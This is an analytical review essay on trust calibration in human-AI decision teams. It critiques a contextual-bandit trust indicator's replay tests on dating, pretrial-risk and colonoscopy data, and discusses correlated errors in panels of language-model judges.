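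Even someone who gives an AI's evidence the right weight will make mistakes. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as the weight people put on the AI's evidence when they combine it with their own. Suppose a person working alone is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 80%, and their evidence does not overlap. According to the paper's formulas, a person who combined the evidence perfectly would be right on about 84%. *T* would then be 16 per 100 decisions, even though the person's trust could not be improved.

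Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. Participants gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. In a simulation, correcting the weight raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points for people paired with GPT-4o and by almost nothing for those paired with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Under *T*, all the remaining mistakes would also count as miscalibrated trust.

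*T* also doesn't distinguish between too much trust and too little. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for trust calibration, estimates the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness separately and reports the difference, so it can show the direction of the error. But either estimate may be wrong, whereas *T* requires only the rewards. *T* is a reasonable measure of how far a team fell short of perfect decisions, but better trust might not have closed the whole gap.

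### How the indicator labels opinions

*T* can be calculated only after the outcomes are known, while the indicator has to work before the decision. It does so in five steps:

1. Each advisor gives an opinion, and the team settles on a provisional answer.
2. The program puts the known features of the decision, all the opinions and the provisional answer into one list of inputs, the "augmented context".
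3. The bandit estimates the best answer from these inputs.
4. The indicator marks each opinion as trusted if it matches the estimate and as distrusted if it doesn't. It marks the provisional answer in the same way.
5. The team makes its final decision, and the bandit updates its records when the outcome arrives.

In the speed-dating data from Lu and Yin's experiments, the inputs are the participant's first answer, the model's prediction, the participant's answer after seeing that prediction, and 22 features such as attractiveness and shared interests.

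Each label applies to one opinion on one decision. The indicator may mark an AI's diagnosis as trusted for one patient and distrusted for the next, and it keeps no overall score for the AI. It compares each opinion with the bandit's estimate, which may differ from the team's consensus. If the clinician, the AI and the team's provisional answer are all "benign" but the bandit's estimate is "malignant", the indicator marks all three as distrusted.

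In the method, the bandit's options are the possible answers to the question, although the paper's introduction describes them as trusting or distrusting an opinion. The bandit therefore learns to answer the question, and the trust labels come from comparing the opinions with the bandit's answer.

Some questions have more than two possible answers. In another of the data sets, people estimated, in steps of ten percentage points from 0% to 100%, the risk that a released defendant would violate the terms of release. If no opinion matches the bandit's estimate, the indicator can show the estimate as an alternative. The labels don't reflect how close an opinion is to the estimate, so if the estimate is 20%, the indicator marks opinions of 30% and 90% alike as distrusted.

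### LinUCB

Henrique and Santos tried three kinds of bandit. The best known is LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues developed to choose news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page (*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, 2010). In the trust indicator, the bandit chooses among possible answers instead of stories.

For each possible answer, LinUCB keeps a matrix *A*, which records the inputs on the occasions when it chose that answer, and a list of numbers *b*, which accumulates the rewards. *A* starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and *b* starts at zero. For a new decision with inputs *x*, the algorithm works as follows:

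1. For each answer, it calculates a weight for every input: θ = *A*⁻¹*b*.
2. It gives the answer a score, the estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty: θᵀ*x* + α√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*).
3. It chooses the answer with the highest score.
4. When the reward *r* arrives, it adds *xx*ᵀ to *A* and *rx* to *b*, for the chosen answer only.

The bonus makes the algorithm explore, because it is large for answers the algorithm has seldom chosen in similar circumstances. The constant α sets how much the bonus counts.

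The arithmetic is simple if all the cases have the same features, with the AI always answering "malignant" and the clinician "benign". The input can then be the single number 1, so *A* is 1 plus the number of times the algorithm chose the answer, and *b* is the number of times the answer was right. With α = 1, the scores might be:

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 24 | 3 |
| Times right (*b*) | 18 | 2 |
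| *A* | 25 | 4 |
| Estimated reward (*b*/*A*) | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty bonus (1/√*A*) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Score | 0.92 | 1.00 |

LinUCB chooses "benign", although its estimated reward for "malignant" is higher. If the lesion turns out to be malignant, *A* for "benign" rises to 5 while *b* stays at 2, so the score falls to 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85. The algorithm will then choose "malignant" for the next case of this kind. With α below about 0.73, it would have chosen "malignant" in the first place.

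This is a problem for a trust indicator. In the example, the indicator would mark the clinician's opinion as trusted because the algorithm chose "benign" to gather more data about it, although its records favour the AI's answer. A website can show a few visitors a less promising story with little harm, but a doctor who sees the label "trusted" will reasonably take it to mean that the opinion is probably right.

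This exploration is also unnecessary on yes-or-no questions. *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) studies learners that find out only whether their chosen answer was right. When there are only two possible answers, this feedback is enough to identify the correct one. In the example, "malignant" was wrong on 6 of the 24 occasions when the algorithm chose it, so "benign" would have been right on those 6. "Benign" was also right on 2 of the 3 occasions when the algorithm chose it, which makes it the correct answer in 8 of 27 cases, or 30%. LinUCB does not use this information because it keeps a separate record for each answer. Exploration is more useful for choices such as which drug to give, where the feedback covers only the option taken.

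The update printed by Henrique and Santos differs from the standard one in three ways. It omits the identity matrix, so *A* has no inverse at first and the algorithm can't calculate a score. It also omits α, which is the same as fixing it at 1. Most importantly, it calculates the weights from the latest reward alone instead of the accumulated rewards. In the example, the estimated reward for "malignant" would then be 1/24, or about 0.04, if the last such answer was right, and zero if it was wrong. An algorithm that followed this formula could not learn how often an answer is right, so the formula is probably a mistake in the paper and not what the program used.

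Even the standard version of LinUCB gives each opinion the same weight in every context, because its estimated reward is a weighted sum of the inputs. A blurred scan can raise or lower the estimate for "malignant", but it can't change how much the AI's opinion counts. LinUCB therefore can't learn to follow the AI on sharp scans and the clinician on blurred ones, which was the best rule in the earlier example. It could if the designer added inputs that combine image quality with each opinion, but Henrique and Santos don't describe any such inputs.

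### Decision trees and neural networks

A decision tree can represent that rule by splitting first on whether the scan is sharp, then on the AI's opinion in one branch and the clinician's in the other.

Elmachtoub and colleagues use a separate decision tree for each possible answer to predict how likely that answer is to succeed. To explore, the algorithm randomly samples each answer's past records with replacement, fits a tree to each sample, and chooses the answer with the highest predicted chance of success. When there are few records, the trees vary a lot between samples, so the algorithm tries different answers. To avoid dropping an answer for good after one early failure, they suggest either repeating each answer until it succeeds or starting each answer with one invented success and one invented failure.

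Henrique and Santos cite this work but describe a single tree that ends in an answer instead of a predicted chance of success. They do not mention the random samples or any other way of exploring, so it is unclear how their version avoids ruling out an answer too early.

Henrique and Santos's third version is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 15 units. Like a tree, it can weight an opinion differently depending on the context. They attribute the idea to Kakade and colleagues, but that algorithm is linear and has no hidden layer. Kakade's algorithm explores by sometimes answering at random, whereas Henrique and Santos do not say how their network explores. NeuralUCB or NeuralTS would have been a more established choice. *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (2024) notes that both of these neural bandits have performed well and have theoretical bounds on regret.

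### Comparison with a predictor that takes advice as input

On a yes-or-no question, the indicator gives exactly the same information as another advisor that answers the question itself. If the AI's opinion is "yes", then "trust the AI" means the bandit's answer is "yes", and "distrust the AI" means it is "no". Any one label therefore gives the bandit's answer, which determines all the other labels.

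The labels are therefore not separate assessments of each advisor. If two advisors disagree on a yes-or-no question, the indicator always marks one as trusted and the other as distrusted, even if both are guessing and the bandit cannot predict which is right.

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways for people and AI models to work together. A person can decide with the AI's help, a rule or another model can combine their answers, or a program can delegate each case to one of them. As an example of combining answers, they cite a project that used classifications from volunteers and a neural network to identify supernovae. Henrique and Santos stress that their bandit uses every opinion to estimate an answer and does not defer to one party, so it also combines answers. The indicator then shows the team the result to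 help it decide.

According to Nalisnick and colleagues, delegation shouldn't require a full understanding of how every team member behaves. If it did, the program could make the predictions itself and "disband the team". The trust indicator raises a similar question of why one shouldn't simply use the bandit's estimate if it is more accurate than the team's decisions.

One good reason is that people may have information the bandit lacks. For example, a doctor may remember how a patient looked last year. Nalisnick and colleagues also show that a combining model loses information when it receives only a person's answer. A clinician who is 95% sure and one who is 60% sure both answer "malignant", so the model gets the same input from each unless it also receives their confidence. In such cases a person might improve on the estimate.

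To do so, the person would need to know the bandit's confidence, which the label does not show. The label is the same whether the bandit estimates a 51% or a 99% chance of malignancy. Decision-level reliability is a probability, and for yes-or-no questions LinUCB already estimates it as the expected reward. Showing this estimate without the exploration bonus would give the doctor more information than the word "trusted".

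Calling the output trust might still affect how people respond to it. A clinician who sees "distrust the AI on this scan" might look again at what the AI could have missed, but might treat another plain answer as just one more vote. *Dynamic Trust Calibration*, a doctoral thesis (Henrique, 2026), reports that performance improved when participants in a live study could see the indicator. Isolating the effect of the wording, however, would require showing the same estimate to one group as trust labels and to another as a plain answer.

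The name "trust indicator" also hides the fact that the bandit is another advisor. Like any advisor, it may be wrong, so the team needs to know how often it is right and on which kinds of case. Otherwise, the team has only replaced the problem of deciding whether to trust the AI with the same problem about the indicator.

If the bandit is treated as a predictor, it can also be tested by retraining it without the advisors' opinions. If it remains just as accurate, its accuracy comes from what it learned about the question, not about whom to trust. If accuracy falls, the opinions contained useful information, and removing one advisor at a time would show whose opinions mattered.

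### The case for the indicator

Henrique and Santos argue that the indicator can work with any AI system because it needs only the system's opinions, not access to its inner workings. This is an advantage for a hospital or court that buys its AI from a company that keeps the details secret. But the bandit has to learn again if the company changes the model in a way that changes its errors.

The indicator also treats human and AI opinions alike. Many trust-calibration tools assess only whether a person should accept the AI's advice, but this one can also mark the person's own opinion as distrusted. This could help people who find it hard to judge how likely they and the AI are to be right.

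Finally, the indicator leaves the decision to the team, which can ignore the labels. This is useful when someone must take responsibility for the decision or knows something missing from the inputs.

Henrique and Santos write that they knew of no earlier work that used contextual bandits for dynamic trust calibration. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents a closely related tool, Modiste, which uses contextual bandits to learn which form of decision support most improves a particular person's performance. The trust indicator differs from Modiste in that it marks which opinions to follow rather than choosing what help to show.

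### The need for prompt and accurate rewards

The indicator depends on immediate and accurate rewards. Henrique and Santos suggest that future work explore delayed updates or substitute signals for cases where rewards are late, noisy or missing. They also recommend testing the algorithms on earlier or simulated data before using them, partly because a new bandit starts with no data.

Random errors in the rewards slow learning but need not mislead the bandit. If 10% of the recorded outcomes on yes-or-no questions are wrong, an answer that is right 80% of the time will appear right 74% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time will appear right 58% of the time, so their order stays the same. Systematic errors are worse. If the AI makes the same mistakes as the specialist who supplies the "correct" diagnosis, the bandit will learn to mark those mistakes as trusted.

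Leaving the decision to the team causes another difficulty, because the bandit needs the reward for the answer it estimated, and the team may choose a different one. On a yes-or-no question, the outcome still reveals what the bandit's answer would have earned. But if the bandit favours one drug and the doctors give another, nobody learns how the bandit's choice would have worked. The bandit can learn from the drug the doctors gave, but it no longer controls which drugs are tried. Nobody can calculate *T* exactly, since that requires the reward for the best drug, which the patient may not have received.

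Missing outcomes can make LinUCB repeat the same choice forever. In the lesion example, "benign" has the higher score only because the algorithm has rarely tried it. If the team follows the indicator and never examines the lesions labelled benign, the algorithm receives no reward, so neither the estimate nor the bonus for "benign" changes. It keeps marking the clinician's opinion as trusted in every case of this kind, although, judging from its own records, about 70% of these lesions are malignant.

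## What the tests of the trust indicator show

Henrique and Santos evaluated their indicator with a replay test, which runs a method on recorded decisions without anyone acting on its output. They used data from three experiments in which people made decisions with an AI model's advice. Lu and Yin's participants predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), online workers estimated the risk that a released defendant would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), doctors diagnosed bowel growths from colonoscopy videos.

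For each recorded decision, the bandit estimated the best answer and then got a reward based on the recorded truth. The order of the decisions affects what a bandit learns, so Henrique and Santos shuffled them and ran each algorithm 100 times.

Replay can score any answer the bandit gives because the data include the correct answers. But the scores measure how well the bandit would have done by deciding alone, not how people would decide after seeing its labels. Henrique later examined that question in a live study.

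The table gives the average rewards as a percentage of the maximum. "Team" means the person's final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

| | Decisions | Team | AI alone | LinUCB | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating, high agreement | 2,400 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 94.3 | 40.0 | 78.3 |
| Dating, medium agreement | 3,390 | 64.2 | 70.0 | 96.5 | 40.0 | 81.1 |
| Dating, low agreement | 3,240 | 63.4 | 70.0 | 95.6 | 40.0 | 78.7 |
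| Defendants, advice every time | 11,000 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 66.0 | 67.7 | 49.7 |
| Defendants, advice when a program expected it to help | 4,031 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 49.8 |
| Defendants, advice only when it was better | 3,940 | 54.3 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 55.1 |
| Colonoscopy | 8,619 | 69.4 | 73.1 | 79.9 | 50.8 | 91.2 |

### The advertised gain

Henrique and Santos report that rewards increased by 10 to 38%, but they don't say what they are comparing. These are the gains of the best algorithm in each row, recalculated from their totals:

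| | Best algorithm | Gain over the team | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating, high agreement | LinUCB | 47.3% | 34.7% |
| Dating, medium agreement | LinUCB | 50.3% | 37.8% |
| Dating, low agreement | LinUCB | 50.8% | 36.6% |
| Defendants, advice every time | Decision tree | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Defendants, advice when a program expected it to help | Decision tree | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Defendants, advice only when it was better | Decision tree | 18.1% | 7.4% |
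| Colonoscopy | Neural network | 31.4% | 24.7% |

The advertised range fits the comparison with the AI alone if you leave out the 7.4% figure. That comparison is the more demanding one because the AI alone did better than the team in every row.

The percentage gains depend heavily on how the experiments assigned rewards and chose their AI. In the colonoscopy data, a right diagnosis earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. The network was right on 95.6% of cases and the AI on 86.6%, so the network scored 25% more points. If wrong diagnoses had earned 0, the gain would have been 10%. In the dating data, Lu and Yin set the AI's predictions by hand so that 70% were right. Perfect answers would have beaten that AI by 43%, and a less accurate AI by more.

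The table also shows the best of three algorithms, chosen after the results were known. A hospital or court would have to choose one before seeing such results. The decision tree did best on the defendants but worst on everything else. LinUCB was the only algorithm that beat the AI alone in every row, by 6% to 38%.

### Thirty dating profiles, thousands of trials

Every participant in Lu and Yin's first experiment judged the same 30 profiles, so the 2,400 trials in the high-agreement group are 80 people's answers to 30 questions. Each profile appears 80 times in the bandit's data with the same 22 features, AI prediction and right answer, and only the participants' answers vary.

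This creates a risk of leakage, which means that a method does well in a test by using information it wouldn't have about a new case. A program that guesses the first time it sees a profile, and from then on repeats the answer that turned out to be right, would make about 15 mistakes in 2,400 trials. It would score 99.4%, compared with LinUCB's 94.3%, without learning anything about dating or advisors.

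LinUCB's weighted sums can do almost the same job as a list of answers, though it doesn't keep one. A weighted sum of 22 features can reproduce any set of answers to 22 profiles, as long as no profile's features are a weighted combination of the others'. With 30 profiles, it can't always reproduce the answers exactly, but it only needs to score the right answer higher than the wrong one. Unless the features line up in a special way, it can do this for more than 99% of the possible assignments of "yes" and "no" to 30 profiles.

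The results for Lu and Yin's other experiments fit this explanation. LinUCB was more accurate when there were fewer profiles to learn, and its accuracy hardly changed with how often the AI agreed with people. In the second experiment, which used 30 profiles, LinUCB was right on 94.5% to 96.3% of trials. In the third, each participant judged 22 profiles, and LinUCB was right on 98.5% to 99.6% of trials in the four groups. It made about 35, 11, 18 and 10 mistakes in those groups, while the simple program would make about 11 in each.

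It therefore seems very likely that LinUCB mostly learned the answers to particular profiles, not whom to trust. This is an inference from the published totals, since Henrique and Santos don't report results for profiles the bandit had never seen. But predicting strangers' romantic choices with 95% accuracy from 22 features would be remarkable, particularly as Lu and Yin had chosen six of the first 20 profiles because most people confidently got them wrong.

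The decision tree's results are odd in a different way. It was right on exactly 12 of every 30 trials in all seven groups with 30 profiles and on exactly 8 of every 22 in the other four, and shuffling the trials made no difference. A tree that always gave the same answer would produce this pattern, and the answer was probably "no". In the first experiment, 12 of the first 20 profiles were "yes" and 8 were "no", so always answering "no" would give 12 out of 30 if four of the last ten were "no". Always answering "yes" would give the same total only if all of the last ten were "no", which is incompatible with Lu and Yin's figures for the AI on those ten.

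If so, the tree settled on the less common answer and never tried the other, which can happen to a bandit that doesn't explore. The human-AI team scored about 64%, only slightly better than the 60% that always answering "yes" would have scored.

The totals for the second experiment also seem to contain an error. Lu and Yin designed the AI to be right on 80% of the first 20 profiles in two groups and on 50% in the other two. Adding the seven it got right among the last ten gives 23 out of 30 for the better AI and 17 for the worse one, but the replay has the AI right on 17 out of 30 in all four groups. Henrique and Santos find it remarkable that the team beat the AI in every group. If the better AI was right on 23, or 77%, it beat the teams it advised, which were right on 61% and 63%.

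### A reward for saying that nobody is a risk

In the data on defendants, the reward is 100 minus the distance between the estimated risk and the outcome. The outcome is 100 if the defendant violated the release terms and 0 if not. For example, an estimate of 30% gets a reward of 70 if the defendant complied and 30 if not.

The decision tree earned 744,700, 263,800 and 252,800 points on the three sets, again with no variation between shuffles. Estimates came in steps of ten, so the totals could have been any multiples of ten. That all three are multiples of 100 suggests that the tree only ever gave estimates of 0% or 100%. If it always gave 0%, the first total means that defendants complied in 7,447 of the 11,000 trials, or 67.7%. This matches Noti and Chen's report that 32.6% of the 300 defendants in their sample violated their terms, so the tree almost certainly gave every defendant a risk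 of 0%.

The reward explains why this worked so well. If a defendant has a probability *p* of violating the terms and the estimate is *q*, the expected reward is:

100 × [1 − *p* − *q*(1 − 2*p*)]

When the true risk *p* is below one half, the average reward falls steadily as the estimate *q* rises, so the best estimate is 0%. For a defendant with a true risk of 30%, an honest estimate of 30% earns 58 points on average, while an estimate of 0% earns 70.

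The participants had no reason to answer this way, because Noti and Chen paid them by a quadratic rule, 1 − (estimate − outcome)², which earns the most on average when people report the probability they believe. For the same defendant, an estimate of 30% earns 0.79 on average and an estimate of 0% earns 0.70. The replay therefore gave people lower scores for the kind of answer the payment rule rewarded.

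Noti and Chen report both kinds of score, so the two can be compared. The figures below are for the people who saw the AI's advice every time. The scores for the constant answers are calculated from the share of trials with compliant defendants, which was 67.7%.

| | Linear score, as in the replay | Quadratic score, as in the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Always 30% | 0.571 | 0.781 |
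| Team | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| AI alone | 0.603 | 0.802 |

Always answering 0% ranks first under the linear rule and last under the quadratic one. Under the quadratic rule, the team did slightly worse than someone who gave every defendant a risk of 30%.

The trust labels would have been useless. According to Noti and Chen, the AI never estimated a risk of 0%, so an indicator that always favoured 0% would have marked the AI's opinion as distrusted every time. The labels would have been worst in the set where participants saw advice only when the AI's estimate was closer to the outcome than their own first estimate. The replay of that set seems to have included only the trials with advice, since the number of trials matches the number of times participants saw it. If so, distrusting the AI would have been wrong in every one of them.

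On all three sets, LinUCB did worse than the constant answer of 0%, even though each defendant appears about 37 times in the largest set. Seven features are far too few for a weighted sum to fit the outcomes of 300 defendants. This contrast with the dating data is further evidence that LinUCB succeeded there by fitting a few repeated profiles.

### Noti and Chen's own test of when to advise

Noti and Chen had collected these data to test a similar idea, that an AI could help people more by giving advice only when it was likely to improve their decision. This requires estimating, for each defendant, whether the AI's opinion is better than the person's.

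They made this estimate with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They trained it on 6,250 risk estimates that 250 people had made without advice in an earlier experiment. The forest used the defendant's features, the AI's estimate and the person's estimate to learn to predict whether the AI's estimate was closer to the outcome than the person's.

Noti and Chen then assigned 1,096 new participants to five groups, and each person judged 50 of the 300 defendants. Everyone first gave an estimate without help. One group never saw the AI's estimate, one saw it at random, and one saw it every time. A fourth group saw it only when the forest predicted it would be better than the participant's own, and a fifth only when it actually was better, which could be determined only because the outcomes were on record.

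| Advice | Share of cases with advice | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| At random | 25% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Every time | 100% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| When the forest expected it to help | 37% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| When it really was better | 39% | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The group that used the forest's selection did better than every other group except the one whose program knew the outcomes. The forest correctly identified whether the AI's estimate was better in 74.1% of cases. This is a moderate improvement on the 62.5% that a program would have achieved by never showing the forest's group any advice.

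The participants also followed advice more often when it was rare. They adopted the AI's exact estimate 73.5% of the time when the forest chose which cases came with advice, compared with 30.5% when they saw advice every time. The program also told people in the forest group that their own estimate probably had a high error, which may have contributed. But this warning can't explain most of the difference, because people who got advice at random, without the warning, adopted the AI's estimate 68.3% of the time. Within that random group, people who happened to get less advice followed it more often.

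The forest's training target has a weakness similar to that of the replay's reward. Most defendants comply, so the lower of two estimates is usually closer to the outcome, even when the higher one is a better estimate of the probability. The forest may therefore have learned to show advice mainly when it would lower the person's estimate. The error rates fit this. Compared with people who saw advice every time, the forest group wrongly classed fewer compliant defendants as high-risk (22.9% versus 38.0%) but missed more of those who violated their terms (51.4% versus 41.8%). The forest group's advantage was also four times as large on the linear score as on the quadratic one.

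Still, the improvement on the quadratic score was statistically significant, so the method's gains did not come only from a flawed reward. Its practical value is less clear, since always answering 30% would have earned about the same quadratic score as the forest group. The participants were online workers with little information about each defendant, and judges might respond differently.

This experiment is a much stronger test than the replay of whether a program can learn when to trust an AI, because the forest had to work on new people and new defendants, and the participants could react to what it showed them.

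### How doctors used the AI's advice

Reverberi and colleagues showed 504 colonoscopy videos to 21 endoscopists, doctors who specialise in such examinations. Each video showed one lesion, and the doctors judged whether it was an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. They watched every video twice, at least two weeks apart. The first time, the AI only marked the lesion's position. The second time, it also displayed a diagnosis, which could change from one frame to the next. Laboratory examination of the tissue established the correct diagnosis.

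With the AI's diagnoses, the doctors' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%, counting "uncertain" answers as wrong. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by 1.85. The doctors could thus tell good advice from bad to some extent.

They seem to have done this by noticing when the AI hesitated. The AI stated no confidence level, but it sometimes wavered between diagnoses or gave none for part of a video. The doctors rated how confident it appeared, and these ratings were informative:

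| Doctor's rating of the AI's confidence | AI was right | Doctor switched to the AI's diagnosis after first disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 66.7% | 27.8% |
| Low | 71.8% | 43.8% |
| High | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| Very high | 90.9% | 88.8% |

This is encouraging evidence that doctors calibrated their trust on individual decisions without any indicator. The last column may exaggerate that calibration, because doctors rated the AI's confidence and made their diagnoses in the same session. Some may have rated the AI as confident because they had already decided to agree with it. The experiment also had no group that watched the videos twice without the AI's diagnoses, so some of the improvement in accuracy could have come from practice.

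The 11 less experienced doctors benefited more: their odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 61%, compared with 15% for the ten experts. Wrong advice also misled the experts more easily. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that experts may have accepted doubtful warnings of an adenoma because missing one is worse than a false alarm.

The conclusion that doctors and AI together did better than either alone depends on how one counts the AI's unclear outputs. When the doctors could identify a definite diagnosis in its output, the AI was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the team. If outputs that the doctors found uncertain or didn't notice count as errors, the AI's accuracy falls to 72.9%. A later review, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* (2026), reports that endoscopists using AI often perform worse than the AI alone, partly because they accept some wrong advice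 and dismiss some good advice.

### The colonoscopy replay

The 21 doctors made 10,584 diagnoses with the AI's help, but the replay includes only 8,619 of them. Henrique and Santos don't explain the difference. The reward isn't defined for an answer of "uncertain", so they may have dropped cases in which the doctor or the AI gave no definite answer. If so, the test leaves out many of the cases where help would be most useful.

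On the remaining cases, accuracy works out to 84.7% for the team, 86.6% for the AI alone, 90.0% for LinUCB and 95.6% for the neural network. The network seems less likely here to have learned the answers to particular items, although each video appears about 17 times on average. Henrique and Santos describe the 11 features as measures of confidence, expertise and beliefs about the diagnosis. In Reverberi and colleagues' data, such measures are mostly broad categories and vary between doctors who watched the same video, so they would probably not be enough to identify one lesion among 504.

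The network's result is still surprisingly good. The doctors' first diagnoses were right in 80.3% of these cases. If the doctors and the AI erred independently, both would be wrong in 2.6% of cases, and choosing the correct diagnosis whenever either had it would give 97.4% accuracy. The network would then have achieved more than four fifths of the possible gain over the AI alone. Some lesions are probably hard for both, which would make the possible gain smaller and the network's result even more surprising. The AI was right only 90.9% of the time when doctors thought it was very confident.

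One possible explanation is that one of the features revealed the correct diagnosis. Reverberi and colleagues' list of variables includes several calculated from the laboratory result, such as whether the doctor's diagnosis was correct. Anyone who knows that the doctor said "adenoma" and was right also knows the answer. A neural network can learn to combine the doctor's diagnosis with whether it was correct, but LinUCB's weighted sum can't, which would fit the network's large lead. This is only a conjecture, since Henrique and Santos don't mention using such a variable. A full list of their 11 features would show whether they did.

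LinUCB's improvement of 3.4 points over the AI alone is more believable. The doctors' confidence and the AI's apparent confidence both helped predict who was right, so an algorithm could plausibly gain a few points by weighing them better than the doctors did. If the features were sound, this is the most promising result in the replay.

### A sounder test

A better test could use much of the same data. It would need to differ from the replay in five ways.

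1. **New items:** All trials with the same lesion or defendant should go either into the training data or into the test data. For example, the bandit could learn from 400 of the colonoscopy videos and then diagnose the other 104. Ideally, the doctors in the test would be new too, as Noti and Chen's participants were.
2. **Simple competitors:** The test should include the best constant answer, the AI alone, and the same algorithm retrained without the opinions, to separate what it knows about the cases from what it knows about the advisors. A version that sees only the opinions would show how much the context adds.
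3. **Honest probabilities:** The algorithm should report how likely each opinion is to be right, and a quadratic rule should score these probabilities. For numerical estimates such as a defendant's risk, the same rule should score the estimate itself.
4. **Later data:** The test cases should come from a later period than the training cases. Shuffling mixes the two, so it hides the effect of changes in the AI, the people or the cases. The defendants in Noti and Chen's source data were arrested between 1990 and 2009, which leaves room for such a split.
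5. **A choice made in advance:** The researchers should choose between LinUCB, the tree and the network using only the training data.

The dating data cover too few profiles for such a test. If the bandit learned from 20 profiles and the researchers tested it on the other ten, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Adding participants would barely help, because they would all be judging the same ten profiles. Lu and Yin's pilot study would be a better starting point because it covered 214 profiles, but its participants received no AI advice.

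The number of distinct items also matters for judging statistical significance. Henrique and Santos report that the best algorithm in each data set did significantly better than the team, but they calculated significance from 100 shuffles of the same trials. The shuffles measure how much the results depend on the order of the cases. To estimate how much the results would vary with new cases, a researcher could repeatedly draw random samples of lesions or defendants, keeping all the trials for each one together, and rerun the comparison on each sample.

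## When most advisors are wrong together

In the replay, the trust indicator received the true answer after every decision. A team that seldom learns the true answer may use the advisors' majority verdict instead. This works only while most advisors are right, because a program that learns from the verdict also learns the majority's mistakes. With language models, researchers can measure how often the majority is wrong by giving many models the same questions.

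### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions), pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options), they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

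Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so advisors who are wrong should agree more often than if they picked at random. The majority is still wrong when most advisors choose the same tempting option. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%.

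In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. In the MNLI and SNLI data sets, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations.

| | Models | Majority vote | Best single model | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | about 98% |
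| MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% |
| SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% |

The 98% is calculated from the 15 models' average accuracy of 75%. The other figures in that column come from Kohli's simulations, which allow for some items being harder than others.

Kohli also expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth:

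*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

On MNLI, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Dawid-Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

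Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the models' answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. By the same formula, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this comparison favors people because a mistake that most of them made would have counted as the correct answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But forecasting errors include surprises that nobody could have foreseen. If two perfect forecasters both gave a 10% chance to an event that then happened, their errors would be identical. The human figure comes from different questions, so the gap may partly reflect how predictable the events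 were.

### Why more advisors may not help

Correlated errors do not always leave a large panel wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the condition for yes-or-no questions. Let *S* stand for circumstances that affect all the advisors, and *p*(*S*) for each advisor's chance of being right in those circumstances. As the panel grows:

P(majority is wrong) → P(*p*(*S*) < ½)

Suppose each advisor is right 80% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. One advisor is then right on 75% of all questions, a majority vote of nine is right on 89%, and adding more advisors can raise this only to 90%. On the difficult tenth, voting lowers accuracy from 30% for one advisor to 10% for a panel of nine and almost zero for a very large panel.

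Comparing advisors in pairs may not reveal how often most of them are wrong together. Suppose three advisors are each wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if their errors were independent. Two different cases fit these rates. In one, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and exactly one is wrong on each of the others. In the other, exactly two are wrong on three quarters of the questions, and none are wrong on the rest.

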